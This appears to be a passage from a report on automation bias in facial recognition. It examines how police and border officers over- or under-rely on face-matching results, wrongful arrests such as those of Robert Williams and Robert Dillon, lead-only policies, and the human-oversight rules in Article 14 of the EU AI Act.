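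Working systems are right more often than most simulated ones, which may make staff trust them more. But a system's overall accuracy can differ greatly from the accuracy of the answers that reach a reviewer. Suppose 100,000 travellers, ten of them impostors, use a passport gate that catches every impostor but wrongly rejects 1% of genuine travellers. Officers would then check about 1,000 genuine travellers and ten impostors, so 99% of the gate's "different people" answers would be wrong. Officers who learn that most rejections are wrong have good reason to overrule the gate, and they may let through an impostor it has caught. The main danger may therefore be underreliance. Overreliance matters in the rare cases when the gate accepts an impostor, since no alert prompts the officer to look.

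Most of the people a police search returns are the wrong person. If a search returns 50 different people, at least 49 are wrong.

### What the screens show

A Michigan State Police examiner described one police display in a January 2023 deposition, *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2024). Her system ran each photograph through two algorithms that searched the state's driver's licence photographs and mugshots, and a third that searched an FBI database. Each of the first two returned 243 faces or none, and the third returned 50 or none. The faces appeared in order of similarity, with a score directly below each one.

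Coulson testified that she did not look at the scores. With a clear photograph she usually compared about the first 25 faces, and with a poor one about the first 150. Even if she ignored every score, the order of the faces determined which ones she examined, and it would still do so if the scores were hidden.

Italian police see a similar ranked list of 50 candidates. Live facial recognition instead compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist and alerts officers to a possible match. London's Metropolitan Police calls it "a real-time aid to help officers locate people" on the list, as quoted in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026). An alert concerns one person, so it resembles the experiments' "same" label more than a candidate list does, and the officer must respond before that person walks away. The passport-gate display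 that Fysh and Bindemann imitated also gives one answer for each traveller.

Detectives who request a search may see much less than the examiner. In Michigan, Coulson returned a short "investigative lead" report with one name on it. The detective did not get the galleries or Coulson's notes on the comparison.

### What officers did with a match

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition in a 2019 report. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), they found that officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. Officers cannot have accepted more than 100% of the matches, so at most a third were correct. At least two of every three matches that officers accepted must have been false.

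This is the most direct field evidence of deference, but it has no baseline. Officers comparing the same faces without an alert would have made some of the same mistakes. Some officers may also have called a match credible because it was good enough to justify stopping someone and asking their name, which takes less certainty than declaring the match correct.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft of watches that he had not committed, and held him for about thirty hours. Coulson, the reviewer, had run the face search with two algorithms. One ranked his licence photograph ninth, and the other did not include him among the 243 faces it returned. She knew this and, by her own testimony in his lawsuit, did nothing with the information.

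She chose him although eight other faces scored higher, and testified that she did so because of similarities in his nose, lips, facial hair and other features. She then emailed the lead report to a senior colleague for peer review, without the galleries or her notes. The colleague agreed with it but had seen only the candidate she had already chosen, so the agreement added little independent evidence.

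According to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*, the report sent to Detroit had a warning in bold capitals at the top that the result was an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest. Detectives arranged a photo lineup, and the arrest followed.

The second case, which involved a match score, began in 2023 when a man tried to lure a child out of a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A sergeant at the sheriff's office ran photographs of the man through a face search, and the investigator wrote in his notes that they had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and the charges did not stand. His lawyers, who quote the notes in their *First Amended Complaint* (2026), allege that the sergeant gave no warning about the result's limits and did not mention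 other candidates or their scores. They also believe that the photographs the sergeant searched were pictures of a computer screen playing the restaurant's footage.

The investigator repeated the 93% figure in his application for an arrest warrant, though neither he nor the judge had any way to tell what it meant. According to the complaint, he also left out several reasons for doubt. The restaurant's manager had called the man a regular customer. Licence-plate cameras in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around the time of the crime. Dillon had denied by phone ever visiting the town and had described a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

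These are one side's allegations in a case still before the court, though anyone with the police file can check the quotations. If the quotations are accurate, the investigator acted much like the students in Skitka's flight simulator experiment, who followed a recommendation that their instruments contradicted.

In both cases a witness then picked the candidate's photograph, which looked like confirmation. According to the complaint, such a choice proves little because a search returns the people in the database who look most like the suspect. Police then place the chosen candidate's photograph among "fillers", pictures of innocent people who resemble the candidate. The candidate will usually look more like the real offender than the fillers do, so even a witness who remembers the offender well may choose the wrong person, misled by the same resemblance that misled the algorithm.

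Such lookalikes are hard to avoid in a large database. The Florida system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Even with a threshold that wrongly matches only one in a million pairs of photos of different people, a search of that many images would return about 38 pictures of the wrong people.

Dillon's lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed an incorrect face search, and more than half involved a lineup of this kind. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) links a series of wrongful arrests to faulty use of the technology and careless investigation. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) faults Jacksonville police for treating search candidates as probable cause.

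Such cases show that officers sometimes defer to the algorithm, but not how often. They come to light because the police were wrong, whereas no lawsuit follows when an officer rejects a bad candidate. They also cannot show whether an error came from automation bias, haste, or an investigator's wish to close the case.

### Treating a match as a lead

Many American police forces have a rule that a match is only a lead. The Jacksonville Beach police had such a rule when they arrested Dillon. Under an order in effect since April 2022, search results were "strictly investigative leads". Dillon's lawyers say the order gave no guidance on what else an officer needed before asking for a warrant.

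Warnings of this kind have a poor record. The ACLU of Maryland, part of the civil liberties organisation that has represented Williams, wrote to the state's police that in most of the known wrongful arrests, officers had received such a warning and made the arrest anyway. Clearview AI states that its results are inadmissible in court, but police in Cleveland used one to get a search warrant. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that the judge threw out the evidence and compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant.

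The experiments give little reason to think that warning officers would stop an algorithm's labels from influencing them, since the labels still influenced participants who were told to ignore them.

A lead-only rule is more likely to work if an arrest requires evidence that the search did not produce, because the rule then does not depend on the officer resisting the match. Detroit adopted such a rule in May 2024 and agreed to keep it when it settled Williams's lawsuit. Under the terms attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), detectives may not arrest someone or seek a warrant based only on a match and a lineup identification. They need further independent and reliable evidence, such as phone data or DNA. For four years, the department also may not weaken its protections against lineups that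 include a photograph from a face search, or lineups for people who did not witness the crime. These provisions directly address the lookalike problem.

Detroit's lead reports must now describe flaws in the searched photograph, give the date of the candidate's picture, and state how many other pictures of that person the database holds. The date and the count could help a detective notice that a system had picked out one old photograph and missed several newer ones, though no experiment has tested whether they do. The reports need not include the score or the rank, so a detective may not see a percentage that could be misread.

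Detroit's directive also requires two examiners and a supervisor to sign off on each lead. This safeguard is probably weaker than the number of signatures suggests, because the first examiner has to "corroborate this lead" with the second, which implies that the second knows whom the first chose. A blind second check would catch more errors, but the directive does not require one.

Courts may push other police forces in the same direction. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit against a detective and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also denied the detective immunity at that stage, so officers now have a personal reason to look for other evidence. How much the ruling protects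 people depends on whether courts accept a lineup built around the match as corroboration.

In Britain, the Metropolitan Police calls facial recognition an "aid", which leaves the decision with an officer. *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020) reports that a 2018 evaluation of South Wales Police proposed replacing "automated" with "assisted" in the technology's name. Neither word is likely to change what officers do. London officers already had the final say when they accepted so many false matches, and a similar change of wording made no significant difference in the Adelaide experiment on task roles.

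### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. *Article 14* (European Commission, consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, to interpret that output correctly, and to override it.

For remote biometric identification, such as searching a watchlist for a face in a crowd, the article also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The requirement doesn't apply to a passport gate that only checks a traveller against their own passport, because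 the gate verifies a claimed identity.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 without changing the wording of Article 14. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the start date for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and migration moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Some border systems have longer, because AI components of the EU's large shared databases have until 31 December 2030 if they enter service before 2 August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

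The experiments support the awareness requirement least, for the same reason that warnings do little. The duty to make output interpretable looks more promising, because a reviewer can use a score only if they know the threshold.

The two-person rule could help if "separately" means that the second person does not know the first one's answer, but the article does not specify this. According to the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a recital (an explanatory passage before the Act's articles) allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, so an operator who has already accepted an alert could count. In the Williams case, two people also approved the lead.

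### Where human review pays off

The best evidence for human review comes from Edakoth and colleagues. Their untrained volunteers caught about 80% of the false matches that passed the strictest threshold, and the researchers expect trained examiners to do better. But the volunteers accepted only 67% of the genuine matches they were shown, which were hard pairs that the algorithms had scored lowest.

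Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a police unit receives 100 leads, 80 of which name the wrong person. Reviewers with these error rates would pass about 17 of the wrong leads and 13 of the 20 right ones. They would miss about seven real suspects but remove about 63 innocent people from the investigation. More than half of the remaining leads would still be wrong, so police would need other evidence.

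The same trade-off looks poor at a passport gate. If officers rechecked all 100,000 travellers in the earlier example and wrongly doubted only 1%, they would stop about 1,000 genuine travellers. A gate that meets Frontex's standard accepts fewer than one impostor in 1,000. With ten impostors in every 100,000 travellers, officers would have to recheck at least 100 groups of that size, on average, to find one impostor the gate had missed.

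These calculations overstate how well reviewers perform, because they leave out the influence of a label. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that oversight rules are unlikely to protect people even when reviewers have real discretion, because reviewers defer to the system when it is wrong and can add inconsistencies. Automation can also weaken reviewers' sense of responsibility. Edakoth and colleagues point out that standards for testing biometric systems measure the algorithm without its reviewers. A police force buying a system therefore cannot learn from such tests how many false matches its own staff would catch.

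Police can also check evidence other than the face, such as licence-plate records, which gives them an advantage over both the algorithm and the volunteers. In Dillon's case, the investigator asked for those records on 9 January 2024, and an analyst ran the search three days later, more than six months before the investigator applied for the warrant on 31 July.
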